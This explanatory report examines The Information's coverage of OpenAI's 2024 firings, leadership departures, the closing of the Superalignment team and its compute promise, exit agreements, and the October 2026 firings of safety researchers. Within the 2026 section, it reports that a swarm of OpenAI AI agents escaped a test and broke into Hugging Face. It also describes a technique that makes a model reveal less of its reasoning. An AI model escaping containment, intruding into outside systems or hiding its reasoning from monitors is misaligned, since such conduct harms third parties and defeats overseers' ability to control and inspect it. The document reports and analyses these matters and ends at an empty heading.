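# The Information's reporting on OpenAI's firings, departures and safety-team turmoil in 2024

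## What did The Information report, and who were its sources?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, lost much of its leadership in 2024. In April it fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. In May the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI more capable than people, resigned, and the company closed the team. In September its chief technology officer and two other research leaders announced their exits on the same day. The Information, a subscription technology and business news site, broke some of these stories and gave background on others, relying mostly on unnamed sources. The reliability of its reports depends on who those sources were and what they were in a position to know.

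### OpenAI, the ouster and the people involved

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015. Altman, who had run the startup incubator Y Combinator, became chief executive in 2019. He set up a for-profit subsidiary and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, this raised questions about how the new business would fit the board's mission of safe AI. The original nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. By the autumn of 2023 it had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo.

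On Friday, November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Axios, *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, 2024). Staff then threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned within days under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo remained (Fortune, 2024). Altman took back his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation cleared him.

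By then, Sutskever had lost his board seat but was still chief scientist, at least in title. *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) cited reports that nobody had seen him in the office since the attempt. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, was still working there. Murati was chief technology officer again. After the New York Times reported on her part in the ouster, she told staff that she had "fought the actions aggressively", in a message reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). She has since given sworn testimony about that weekend, and Sutskever has done the same about his own part.

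Jessica Lessin left The Wall Street Journal to found The Information in 2013. Full access cost $399 a year at its tenth anniversary, according to Roush (2023), in *How The Information has thrived in the past decade*. The Information now also sells advertising to brands, but it built its business on subscriptions, which brought in more than 90 percent of revenue five years in, according to Digiday's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*. Such a business depends on exclusives and has to advertise each one without giving it away. Anyone can read an article's headline and first paragraphs, but only subscribers can read the rest.

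### Safety against speed

Within a day of Altman's firing, Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that the ouster "followed internal arguments among employees" about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. They cited "people with knowledge of the situation" as their sources on the arguments. They also had a transcript of the staff meeting that OpenAI called after the firing, where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the board had carried out a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

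The transcript is good evidence that employees asked those questions, but much weaker evidence of why the board acted. The reporters wrote that, to some employees, the question implied that Sutskever "may have felt" Altman was commercializing the technology too fast, at the possible expense of safety. So the link between the firing and safety in the article's opening rests on what some employees inferred about Sutskever's thinking from a colleague's question. The reporters hedged this properly, even using the verb "followed", which gives the order of events without claiming a cause.

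In The Information's next article, Victor and Efrati cited "several people with knowledge of the situation" in reporting that three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, had resigned on the Friday night. They kept the earlier framing and read the resignations as a sign of "long-simmering divisions" over AI safety practices. But Mądry ran the team that evaluated OpenAI's models for dangers, and he resigned over the removal of Altman, who was supposedly the one moving too fast. The company did not divide neatly into people who worried about risk and people who did not. That same weekend, The Information also ran a headline about an internal memo that attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance".

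Six months later, when Sutskever resigned in May 2024, Moon described the ouster, without the earlier hedges, as an attempt to remove Altman "over safety concerns" and credited The Information with reporting that Sutskever felt the company was moving too quickly. People closer to the decision gave other reasons. *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg story reprinted by The Star, cited sources who described Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and a perceived lack of transparency with directors. Toner said on the record in a May 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and she rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors. The directors may still have thought Altman was not fully open about safety, but these accounts make it harder to argue that they fired him for moving too fast.

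The Information also identified two men in its 2024 headlines by their loyalties in November 2023. In April it called one of the fired researchers an "Ally of Sutskever", and in July it called Mądry a "Onetime Ally of CEO Altman". Readers new to either man learned which side he had been on before they learned much about what had happened to him.

By the autumn, The Information's explanation had shifted. Its long article on the departures, *Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn*, opens with board members questioning Murati and others in 2023 about Altman's management style, including a "tendency to pit other leaders against each other". *Editor's Pick*, Lessin's (2024) email recommending the article to readers, listed burnout, turf wars and frustration over pay. Neither her summary nor the article's opening paragraphs mention safety.

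### The reports of 2024

The Information's coverage began with an exclusive on the April firings, followed by a July report on Mądry and an August exclusive on three senior figures. It then published a September newsletter on Murati, the article on staff churn, and an October piece on Brockman's expected return.

| Date (2024) | Reporters | Central claim | Sourcing as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Erin Woo, Stephanie Palazzolo | OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking | "a person with knowledge of the situation" |
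| July | Palazzolo | OpenAI moved Mądry from the Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, to a research role | "the company told staffers"; "a person who saw OpenAI's announcement" |
| August | Palazzolo, Jon Victor, Amir Efrati | Brockman is on extended leave; co-founder John Schulman has joined the rival company Anthropic; product leader Peter Deng has left | "a person with direct knowledge of the moves" |
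| September 26 | Palazzolo, Kalley Huang | Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, head of post-training, are leaving in the middle of a fundraising round | "leaders told staff yesterday" |
| Late September | Palazzolo, Woo, Efrati | Turf wars, burnout and pay demands lie behind the exits | None in the free opening |
| October | Palazzolo, Efrati | Brockman should be back within about a month and will have to coexist with Altman | "as senior leaders expect him to" |

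Non-subscribers can read only the opening paragraphs of these six articles and the two from November 2023. The wording in the right-hand column comes from those paragraphs, and the paywalled text may cite more people.

The Information was the first to report the April firings, Mądry's move and the August changes, which its reporters called "previously unreported". Other outlets caught up on the August changes in about a day. The South China Morning Post reported that Brockman said he was taking leave until the end of the year and that a spokesperson confirmed Deng's exit, while Data Center Dynamics quoted at length from the explanation Schulman posted on X. CNBC found its own sources for Mądry's reassignment, in a story also published by NBC Connecticut as *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The April firings took longer, and when Hemmadi (2024) asked OpenAI for comment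 for *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, the company did not immediately respond.

The Information did not break the news of the year's biggest departures. Sutskever announced his exit on X on May 14, and Leike announced his within hours. Wired and Bloomberg then carried OpenAI's confirmation that the Superalignment team had closed. The closing was common knowledge by the end of the month, when *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) treated it as background to the new board. Murati announced her departure on September 25, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024), and Altman announced McGrew's and Zoph's later that day. Palazzolo and Huang wrote the next morning, adding that OpenAI was trying to raise between $5 billion and $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation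 and wondering whether prospective investors had known about the exits.

### What one unnamed source can establish

Readers have only a descriptive phrase by which to judge an unnamed source. "Direct knowledge of the moves" suggests someone who took part in them or heard about them from those who did. "Knowledge of the situation" could describe an executive, a lawyer, a friend of one of the fired men or a colleague repeating office talk. Readers can't tell from either phrase whose side the source was on, which mattered because the company had split into camps five months earlier.

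A single source of this kind can establish an event like the two firings fairly well, because the company and the two men can deny it and rival reporters can check it. The Information's record on events in this period is good. The August moves all happened, and so did Mądry's. Brockman did return, three months after announcing his leave, as The Information later reported in a headline.

The source for the April article supports the claim that OpenAI fired the two researchers for allegedly leaking information, but one person's account cannot show that either man leaked anything. Woo and Palazzolo accordingly used the word "allegedly" and wrote that it was "not clear" what information the men had leaked. Aschenbrenner later disputed the company's grounds for firing him.

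One sentence in Palazzolo's July report mixes a checkable fact with a judgment. It quotes OpenAI's announcement, which her source had seen, as saying that Mądry would take on a "bigger role within the research organization", then describes the new job as apparently not "nearly as prominent" as the old one. That opinion is reasonable, but seeing the announcement made the source no better placed to hold it than anyone else who had read the same text. In Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, a spokesperson repeated the company's version. Palazzolo's headline used the verb "Removes", which matched her source's view.

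Using more sources helps, though they may have interests of their own. In a newsletter for The Information from about October 1 on the researchers who still mattered at OpenAI, Palazzolo wrote that she had drawn on former and current employees "as well as competitors". Those competitors were busy hiring OpenAI's people and had reason to play down the talent that remained. Public data can correct for some of this. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* compared public employment records with the names on the open letter that most employees had signed during the ouster, and found that few signers had left. "Staff churn" was therefore a misleading description of the company below its top ranks, where it was accurate.

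### How the paywall shapes the retelling

Most people learned of the April firings second-hand, from writers who seem to have had little more than the free paragraphs of The Information's article. Hemmadi handled this well, attributing the news to "a source" who had told The Information, but others did worse. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said The Information had reported that the sackings followed an internal investigation. McKay's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking* said the same and called the investigation "undisclosed". The investigation mentioned in the free text is the one into Altman, after which he regained his board seat. Both writers probably mistook it for an investigation into the researchers.

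The Information was partly responsible for blurring the two men's roles. It reported in its article that Izmailov "worked on reasoning" and had also spent time on the safety team. But in its post on X, which The AI Daily Brief reprinted, it called both men "AI safety researchers", and The Decoder repeated this in its headline, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. That description made a better story and fitted the frame from November, in which defenders of safety had tried and failed to rein in the company.

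An unofficial repost, *Turbulence at OpenAI*, appears to reproduce the paywalled text of the April article. If the copy is faithful, Aschenbrenner, reached by phone, had no immediate comment, Izmailov did not reply, and no second source backed the leaking claim. In an introduction, the reposter writes that the two men allegedly leaked confidential information "to the board of directors", but nothing in the pasted article supports that.

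## Why were Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov fired?

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. He says he would have received only a warning if he had not already been warned for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his firing. Izmailov has given no known public account, so the only available explanation for his firing is the original accusation of leaking.

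When Woo and Palazzolo reported the firings in The Information in April 2024, they could not say what the men had leaked, and the article's free paragraphs do not mention who received it. Other writers soon supplied the missing details.

### What the retellings added

The most common addition to The Information's report was a recipient for the alleged leak. *OpenAI resignations are reaching an alarming level*, Fast Company Middle East's list of departures from the week Sutskever resigned, said OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking "to journalists". Gizmodo wrote the same about both men. Each outlet credited The Information. *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, a retelling reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, placed the firings "after months of leaks" and linked the two men to company secrets "going public". Nothing in the free paragraphs of The Information's article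 supports the claim that the men talked to the press, though most people would assume that of a leaker at a much-covered company.

Fast Company Middle East also described both men as "strong allies" of Sutskever, but Woo and Palazzolo called only Aschenbrenner an ally. The list adds that neither man's name was on the staff letter that backed Altman during the ouster. The missing names are poor evidence of an alliance with Sutskever, because he signed the letter himself.

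The paywalled part of the article could support either claim, and only the full text can settle the point. The free paragraphs don't mention Aschenbrenner's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI, but The Decoder credits The Information with reporting them. The Decoder's writer therefore seems to have seen more of the article. Yet that writer called only Aschenbrenner an ally and wrote that nobody knew what had leaked. If Woo and Palazzolo had named journalists as the recipients, The Decoder would probably have reported it.

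The Decoder added that the firings came "after an internal power struggle" and raised the possibility that the two men were behind the leak about Q*, an OpenAI project on machine reasoning. It based this on Q* being the only major recent leak and on the men's work fitting the subject. Aschenbrenner's later account of his firing does not involve Q* or the press.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his account of the firing in early June 2024 in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had joined the Superalignment team when it started in 2023. Before that, he worked at a philanthropic fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried until Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

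The dispute began in 2023, when Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or its main algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy. The board members had apparently pressed managers about security.

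The human resources department then gave Aschenbrenner a formal warning for sending the memo to the board. He says an HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he was "probably" not at his "most diplomatic". Despite the warning, OpenAI promoted him a few months before firing him, and Sutskever's praise supported the promotion.

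During Sam Altman's ouster in November 2023, Aschenbrenner declined to sign the staff letter, though he says there was pressure to sign. By then he thought the board should probably resign, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to take its place.

In the spring of 2024 a company lawyer asked to talk to Aschenbrenner, and the conversation quickly turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how tightly a company should guard human-level AI, and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether Aschenbrenner and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had been doing during Altman's ouster. Investigators went through his digital records and questioned some of his colleagues. Then the company fired him.

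The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to human-level AI. Aschenbrenner wrote it in about a day in the autumn of 2023 and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He says sharing documents this way was normal at the time. He had cut a reference to a future computing cluster from the version he sent them, and a link to internal slides did not work for people outside the company.

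When Aschenbrenner asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the company had already published a four-year horizon when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. His answer is good but incomplete, because the four years were OpenAI's deadline for solving a research problem, and a company might reasonably treat its planning date for human-level AI as more sensitive. OpenAI also may not have wanted outsiders to read about the gap in its preparations.

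OpenAI also made two lesser complaints about Aschenbrenner. It accused him of not being forthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to his policy contacts, including a conversation in which he told someone at a think tank that he expected human-level AI to become a government project.

Aschenbrenner says his managers told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because he had already been warned over the security memo. So by his account, the document was the offense, and the earlier warning over the memo was why he was fired for it. Summaries tended to mention only one of the two. The headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* mentions only the memo, though the article covers both. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, wrote that OpenAI had told him explicitly that leaking the document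 was the reason, then quoted a sentence in which he was talking about the memo.

Aschenbrenner's account is credible in part because it includes details that do not help him, such as the forgotten recipients and his admission that he "ruffled some feathers". He also turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing an exit agreement that might have kept him quiet. But he was promoting a long essay on the future of AI, and a story about a laboratory that punished a security warning suited his argument. His word is the only evidence of what managers and lawyers told him in private.

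### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not reply to Transformer's request for comment. Later in June, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that he had seen no denials. He argued that if Aschenbrenner's statements were true, OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower and its HR department had admitted it.

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds its AI. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach. By early July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had said that the company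 appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns inside the company. Their accounts are also consistent on the leaking charge, which he rejects but confirms was the main claim against him.

The two accounts conflict over the memo, which Aschenbrenner calls a major reason for his firing, but the conflict may be narrower than it looks. Bourgeois was talking about the concerns he raised, while he was talking about a formal warning on his record. A company could consider an earlier warning when firing someone for a second offense and still maintain that it didn't object to his opinions. Her quoted remarks don't settle whether he received a warning or whether it contributed to his firing. If it did contribute, that defense is weak, because the warning was for telling directors about a security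 problem at a company they were supposed to oversee. Patel made much the same point in the interview, after suggesting on OpenAI's behalf that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI may be discussing different security incidents. CryptoSlate quotes more of Bourgeois's reply, in which she disputed his description of OpenAI's security, "notably this incident", and said the company had dealt with it and informed the board "before he joined the company". But the incident Aschenbrenner described came a few weeks after he had circulated a memo inside OpenAI, so he must already have been working there. The breach in the Times story happened in early 2023, before the Superalignment team started that July.

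Either Aschenbrenner misremembered the order of events or he meant a different incident. A footnote to Patel's transcript supports the second explanation, stating that an item previously linked at that point "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote does not identify the item, which may or may not have been the early 2023 breach. If he did mean a different incident, the Times tied his memo to the wrong event and OpenAI rebutted a claim he had not made.

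Bourgeois's quoted remarks do not address the loyalty questions, the HR employee's comment about racism or the document. That leaves Aschenbrenner's account as the only detailed one, but employers seldom discuss such matters in public, so the omissions do not confirm it.

Aschenbrenner's account of his own firing doesn't explain why Izmailov was fired. He did not mention Izmailov in it, and OpenAI may have accused the two men of different things. Izmailov could have shared a similar document, talked to a reporter or done neither.

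Aschenbrenner's career did not suffer much. His essay went viral about two months after he lost his job, and he used its argument as the investment thesis for a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion.

### The firings of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three more members of its safety staff. As in the 2024 firings, the accusation concerned information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct.

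Two of the three had worked on the response to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

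Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that each of the three gave a different reason for the firing. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. Balesni, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

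Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the charges in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to inspection. He had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The executive had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

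OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News. It said that the three had violated "clear policies" but did not say which ones or how. Its position on METR is unclear. According to an AFP report, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the company made a charge that included work with an outside evaluator. Forlini found that a week later the company did not link the firings to contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

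The Information did not break this story, but one of its articles figures in the dispute. *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on September 1, described a method that improved a forthcoming model while making it reveal less of its "thinking". Rumors inside OpenAI evidently tied the three to the leak behind the article, because Korbak and colleagues denied being the source and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. OpenAI had not publicly accused them of the leak.

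### How far the cases are alike

Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni each say they lost their jobs for dealing with outside experts as part of their safety work, which they believed was within the norms of the time. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive material first. Wang's case is different because it concerns access to an inbox, and too little is known about Izmailov's case to compare it with the others.

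The similarity suggests that OpenAI had not made clear to its safety researchers when consultation counted as leaking, and that it still had not done so two years later. OpenAI disputes this, saying its policies are clear. But Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which they probably would not have done if they already knew the rules.

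Retaliation is much harder to infer. Safety researchers deal with outsiders more than most employees do, so a company that enforced a confidentiality rule fairly would still catch them more often. Telling fair enforcement from reprisal would require knowing how OpenAI treated people who shared similar material but had never criticized the company, and OpenAI has not published that information.

Some evidence also goes against the idea that OpenAI simply fires its critics. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition on slowing AI development. All three researchers had posted freely about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they were fired. On September 11 Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

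He was out within about three weeks. The timing does not prove a cause, but his former colleagues had to interpret it without knowing what he had done wrong. Wang told them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, employees who cannot tell which conduct was punished have reason to avoid all of it.

The public also loses something if they do. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what people learn about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face was a partial exception, and it depended on the kind of contact that Korbak says OpenAI fired him for.

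## Why did the Superalignment team end, and was safety work losing ground?

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team after both its leaders quit within hours of each other, and moved the remaining members elsewhere in the company. Leike, one of the two leaders, said he left because safety had lost out to products. There is good evidence that research on controlling future, more capable AI lost people and influence at OpenAI in 2024. The departures are much weaker evidence about the safety of the models the company was already selling.

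### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever announced on Tuesday, May 14, that he was leaving. Leike then posted "I resigned", as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024). That Friday Leike explained why in a thread on X. The same day, Field (2024) reported for CNBC, citing a person familiar with the situation, that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team. About 25 people remained on it. The company told them it was reassigning them, according to Kahn (2024) in the Fortune story *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024) reported that other research groups had absorbed them.

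Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and had reached a breaking point. His most quoted line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and AI's effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been short of compute, the computing power used to train and study AI models.

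Sutskever made no complaint like Leike's. In his farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Popular Science nonetheless wrote that he had left "allegedly over similar concerns" to Leike's. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. In court in May 2026, he described the team's work as the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. But that doesn't show that he left because OpenAI neglected safety.

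Sutskever's praise for OpenAI is not much evidence either. At the time, the company required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their equity. It is unclear whether he signed one.

Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep improving, and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more weight on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical work to make later ones safe. If so, the two sides disagreed partly about method. Someone can sincerely believe that researchers learn more about safety by testing existing models than by theorizing about future ones. But OpenAI had created the Superalignment team on the grounds that its current methods would not work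 on AI much smarter than people.

### The promise of 20 percent

Leike's complaint about compute was awkward for OpenAI because of what it had promised when it launched the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words the promise in two ways. The opening announces a new team and says OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the company promises the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams to contribute".

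Someone who read only the first version would expect the compute to go to the team. The second version promises it for a research problem, so other teams working on that problem could claim some of it. Both versions limit the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many retellings dropped this limit. Even Leike left it out in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The limit fixes the amount promised, even if OpenAI's total compute grows. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 400 a year later, it would still have to provide only 20 units, or 5 percent of the new total.

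OpenAI was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI broke its promise.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. Its allocation came from a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. The sources said research chief Bob McGrew delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control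 a stronger one, but one source said it lacked the compute to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the November 2023 ouster, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the shortage followed the ouster, safety work probably suffered because its main defender had lost a power struggle, but if it existed from the start, OpenAI may never have set the compute aside.

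Later reporting favors the second explanation. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that Leike had complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. According to their article, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

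The 1 to 2 percent figure is a share of all OpenAI's compute, while the promise was 20 percent of the July 2023 amount, so the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in the team's ten months for 2 percent of the total to equal the promised amount. If OpenAI owed only 5 percent a year, its compute would have had to grow two and a half times.

The four people may overlap with Kahn's six, and researchers who had lost their team had reason to be bitter. But Leike and William Saunders, who left OpenAI earlier in 2024, both made the complaint under their own names. In written testimony to the Senate that September, Saunders (2024) said the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

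A group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its 20 percent compute commitment and, if not, what share of its compute was going to safety research, according to the letter published by Senator Schatz's office. That summer, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied that the company would uphold the commitment over multiple years, NDTV reported. His letter described it as "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

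The original announcement only partly supports Kwon. OpenAI did say that many teams would contribute, but specifically to aligning superintelligence. It described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Counting that existing work toward the 20 percent would make the promise much easier to keep. The Superalignment team evidently did not get what it had been led to expect, though OpenAI may still be able to keep the promise as written.

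### Was Mądry removed?

Nobody disputes that Aleksander Mądry stopped running the Preparedness team in July 2024 and took a research job in AI reasoning. Palazzolo's story in The Information had "Removes" in the headline but the milder "reassigned" in its first sentence. CNBC wrote, in a story carried by NBC Connecticut, that OpenAI had "removed" him from one role and "reassigned" him to another.

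Altman wrote in a post on X, quoted by Reuters, that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project. This does not contradict the report that Mądry had lost his old job.

The dispute is over whether OpenAI demoted Mądry. The headline's "Removes" is accurate about the Preparedness job if the decision was the company's, as both The Information and CNBC indicated. It would be misleading if Mądry had asked for the change, but he did not respond to Reuters. "Onetime Ally" suggests that he and Altman had fallen out, which nothing in the free paragraphs supports. Read alone, the headline could also suggest that he had been pushed out of safety work altogether, but OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

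The move is ambiguous evidence of decline. It shifted a senior scientist from testing models for catastrophic risks to improving their reasoning. But the Preparedness team survived, and Altman put two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, in charge of it as part of "unifying our safety work". The Information reported that another researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of its work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team, according to NeuronFeed.

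### How many people left, and what could they say?

The best-known figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that OpenAI had had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by late August. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up".

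The estimate is rough. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months when he gave it, and Goldman did not say exactly whom he had counted. Kokotajlo also said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman. Kokotajlo's total may also include Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, who were fired rather than giving up.

The size of OpenAI's safety staff depends on who is counted. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there. His total covered the staff who build guardrails into products, write policies for models and conduct investigations. Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the risks of future AI. Both numbers could be right, because OpenAI could have expanded its product safety teams while losing nearly half of that smaller group.

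Some of those researchers would have left anyway, since rivals were hiring and many people change jobs. But ordinary turnover doesn't explain well why almost half of the group left within months, when few of the employees who had signed the letter backing Altman had left the company.

The law professor Peter Salib went further in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), arguing that people like Leike would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for anyone who took AI risk seriously, because it had the best models to study and immense resources. He rejected the possibility that alignment work had become obsolete and its leaders were protecting their jobs, since Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable.

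That rebuttal is persuasive, but Salib's main argument leaves out other reasons to leave. A researcher could decide that a rival was a better place for safety work, as Schulman did when he joined Anthropic, or start a company, as Sutskever did. Either choice would make sense if OpenAI had become a worse place to do safety research without abandoning safety, which is closer to what Leike described.

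OpenAI's exit agreements make all this harder to judge. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements that forbade them to criticize OpenAI or acknowledge that the restriction existed. Those who broke the agreement risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who refused to sign were told they would lose it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. In his letter to the senators that summer, Kwon promised that the company would not enforce the agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

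The threat did not have to be carried out to keep people quiet, so readers can infer little about why someone left from a polite farewell in early 2024. The agreements also help explain why so much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources, since Kahn's sources told him they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

On June 4, 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only weak obligations to tell governments what they know about the dangers. Republican Senator Grassley later wrote to OpenAI that he was concerned its agreements might be keeping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. The employees' letter shows that some of them did not trust OpenAI to report it if safety work there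 shrank, but the letter was about the whole industry and does not establish that this had happened.

### OpenAI's defense and the trial

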